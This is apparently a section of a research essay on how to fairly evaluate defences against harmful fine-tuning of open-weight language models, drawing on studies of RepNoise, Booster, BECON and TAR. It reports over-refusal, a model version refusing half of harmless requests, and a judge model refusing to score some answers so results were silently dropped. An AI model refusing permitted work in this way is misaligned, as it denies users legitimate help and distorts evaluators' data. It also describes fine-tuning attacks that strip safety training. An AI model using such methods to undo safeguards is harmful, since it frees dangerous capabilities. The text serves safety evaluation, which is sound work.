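Reversals like those in the invented example also happen in real tests. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared defences against harmful fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B. RepNoise is designed to turn the model's internal representations of harmful content into noise. Booster and BECON, the method the paper introduces, train the model so that each step of harmful fine-tuning has less effect. The table shows the share of harmful responses after different amounts of fine-tuning, with one random seed.

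| Passes through the harmful data | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 13.0% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 43.4% | 53.5% | 55.8% |
| Booster | 1.4% | 2.6% | 24.3% | 48.8% | 49.2% | 51.9% |
| BECON | 1.0% | 3.4% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 50.5% | 52.5% |

BECON did better than RepNoise after 5, 10 and 75 passes, but worse after 20 and 50. Booster did better than BECON at five of the six training lengths, but when the researchers varied the learning rate instead, BECON did better at five of six rates. After 100 passes, all three models gave harmful responses more than half the time, so the defences slowed the loss of safety but did not prevent it.

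Some of these reversals may be luck. RepNoise's lead after 20 passes came from a single favourable run. When Nguyen, Le and colleagues repeated the test with two more seeds, RepNoise's rate was 44.4% and 36.9%, and BECON's was 24.6% both times.

### Running the same attack again

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) had already made RepNoise look unreliable. It re-tested RepNoise along with TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance), which tries to remove knowledge useful for biological weapons and stop later training from restoring it. The developers of each defence had reported that it resisted many fine-tuning attacks.

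The original RepNoise test always presented the harmful examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

For TAR, the measure was accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, where guessing scores 25%. In the original test, two attacks restored no knowledge and a third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the repeated runs, all three attacks raised accuracy above 60% at least once, close to the undefended model's accuracy. The original figures were within the range of the new ones, so they weren't wrong, but each was only one result from a wide range.

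Whether to report the average or the worst run depends on the threat. The average describes what will probably happen to a customer who fine-tunes a model once. An attacker can keep trying, and an attack that works in one run out of five has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten independent runs.

Ordinary fine-tuning also has unpredictable effects on safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama-3.2-1B five times on the same general instructions. After four passes through the data, the model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one random seed and 82% with another. Testing a single trained model repeatedly also gave different results, because the model samples its responses.

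A large test set doesn't solve this. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that training the same model with different seeds moved its score about twice as much as the ±3.4 points of sampling error expected from a 1,000-question benchmark. If that means a 95% margin of ±6.8 points for each run, two runs of the same recipe could differ by nearly 10 points by chance. Safety tests may vary more or less, but model A's 3-point lead at the end of the invented example would be meaningless without repeated runs.

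### Equal settings don't make equal attacks

Attacking every model with the same learning rate can mislead, because the rate may suit one model better than another. Qi and colleagues found that TAR seemed to depend on making the first few training steps unstable, which damaged the model before it could relearn anything. Changing the learning-rate schedule removed most of the instability, and the attack then restored much of the lost knowledge far more consistently. Replacing the original training code with a widely used library also made the attacks more reliable. A comparison of SFT, DPO and RL could mislead in the same way if the later training is unstable for only one of the models.

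Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for every combination of attack and model. For each combination, they kept the most harmful result from the settings that lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Each of the 21 models, including five with published defences, scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack.

A test can also mislead if its attack is too weak. A tuned version of Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after a deliberately weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every version of the two defences in that experiment. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of training steps, while the best defences last only several hundred in outsiders' tests.

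A search for the worst setting gives a result that is biased upward, because the highest of 40 noisy scores is probably high partly by luck. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds would correct for this. Each model should also get the same number of tries, since a longer search is more likely to find a weakness.

An attacker needs only one attack that works, and averaging results over many attacks can hide it. TAR's developers tested it against 28 attacks. Only two of them trained a small set of added weights (LoRA), and both broke the defence. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two raised it to 60%, the average would be only 27.5%.

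The choice of attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2026) show in *No, of Course I Can!* that defences concentrated on the opening tokens can look deep only because the tested attacks also act there. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure in any case, because someone running an open model can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources.

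### Nonsense and blanket refusal

A model that can no longer write sensible text gives few harmful answers. After TAR training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct often produced nonsense, even when asked harmless biology questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on school mathematics but only from 65.7% to 55.0% on the MMLU knowledge test, so checking general ability with MMLU alone would have missed most of the damage.

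Broken models can also look dangerous. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B without limiting the loss of ability, its knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%. The model no longer refused, but it probably couldn't have given much useful help.

Over-refusal is easier to mistake for depth because the model's refusals are fluent. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) describe the safety training of a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. One version refused all 16 harmful requests in a small test but also half of the 34 harmless ones. The version they chose refused 15 of the harmful requests and only four of the harmless ones. Judged on ASR alone, the first version would be better by one request. It might also keep a lower ASR during later fine-tuning, but only because there was more unnecessary caution to remove.

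### A perfect training score with no refusals

Menezes and colleagues turned to SFT after three failed attempts to teach refusal with DPO. The first attempt used ready-made preference pairs and didn't improve the model. The second used the model's own harmful answers as the rejected responses. Training accuracy, the share of pairs in which the DPO reward was higher for the refusal, reached about 100%, yet the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The third attempt used other ready-made pairs on a newer version of the model and also failed to make it safer.

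The reported numbers help explain the second failure. The reward for the preferred answers was 0.85 with $\beta$ at 0.1, so their log-probability had risen by 8.5 nats on average. That makes a whole refusal about 4,900 times more likely. But if the gain is spread evenly over 50 tokens, each token gets only 0.17 nats. That would raise the probability of an opening word from 1% to about 1.2%, so the model would still almost always start by complying. Likelihood displacement, in which training makes the safe answer less likely, isn't needed to explain this, because here the refusals became more likely.

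After SFT on refusals mixed with harmless examples, the model refused 97.2% of 218 new harmful requests, compared with roughly 1–3% before. The DPO and SFT runs used different data, so this doesn't show that SFT is generally better. But a comparison should still check each model's own responses before measuring how long its safety lasts, because a model that never learned to refuse could otherwise be mistaken for one with durable safety training.

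### Who decides what counts as harm?

The Manacá project also used a judge, a Claude model that scored responses from 1 to 10, which refused to score any answer to two of the six safety questions. The service returned these refusals as normal replies instead of errors, so the averages left out both questions without any warning. The same problem had affected eight of the project's earlier reports before the researchers noticed.

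Every model was missing scores for the same two questions, so the gap probably didn't favour any of them. A judge that refused to score harmful answers more often than harmless ones would be a bigger problem, because the most harmful answers would drop out of the average.

A separate check against a list of refusal phrases counted six of the final model's 218 responses as failures, but Menezes and colleagues read the six and found that four were refusals in unexpected wording and only one was clearly harmful. This kind of error could bias a comparison of training methods, because SFT on stock refusals produces the phrases on such a list, while RL may produce refusals that the list misses.

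A model can also comply with a request without causing harm. When Fraser and colleagues asked a fine-tuned Llama model for insults to use at a family dinner, it replied with a harmless remark about the economy, which the judge still counted as fulfilling the request. The judge's instructions can also affect the result. Menezes and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing them shifted the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 points, almost as much as model A's entire rise.

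The way researchers present the questions can have a similar effect. An early version of TAR scored about 25% on the dangerous biology questions in the standard format, which is what random guessing would score. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored over 45%. Nguyen, Le and colleagues also found that some earlier studies used overlapping data for safety training, the attack and the final test, so a model could do well partly by remembering particular questions.

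### What a fair comparison needs

Besides matching the safety data and the models' pretraining, a fair comparison should hold these fixed:

- the starting model, preferably one with no earlier safety training
- ASR and over-refusal before the later fine-tuning begins
- the number of settings tried for each safety method, and for each attack on each model
- the judge, its instructions, the prompt format and the sampling settings
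- a set of test questions that appears in neither the safety training nor the attack

It should report:

- ASR throughout the later fine-tuning, including the starting and final levels
- the results of several training runs per method, with their spread
- the most damaging attack as well as the average
- over-refusal and general ability before and after, including tests with written answers
- how many responses the judge left unscored, and how often people reading a sample disagreed with it
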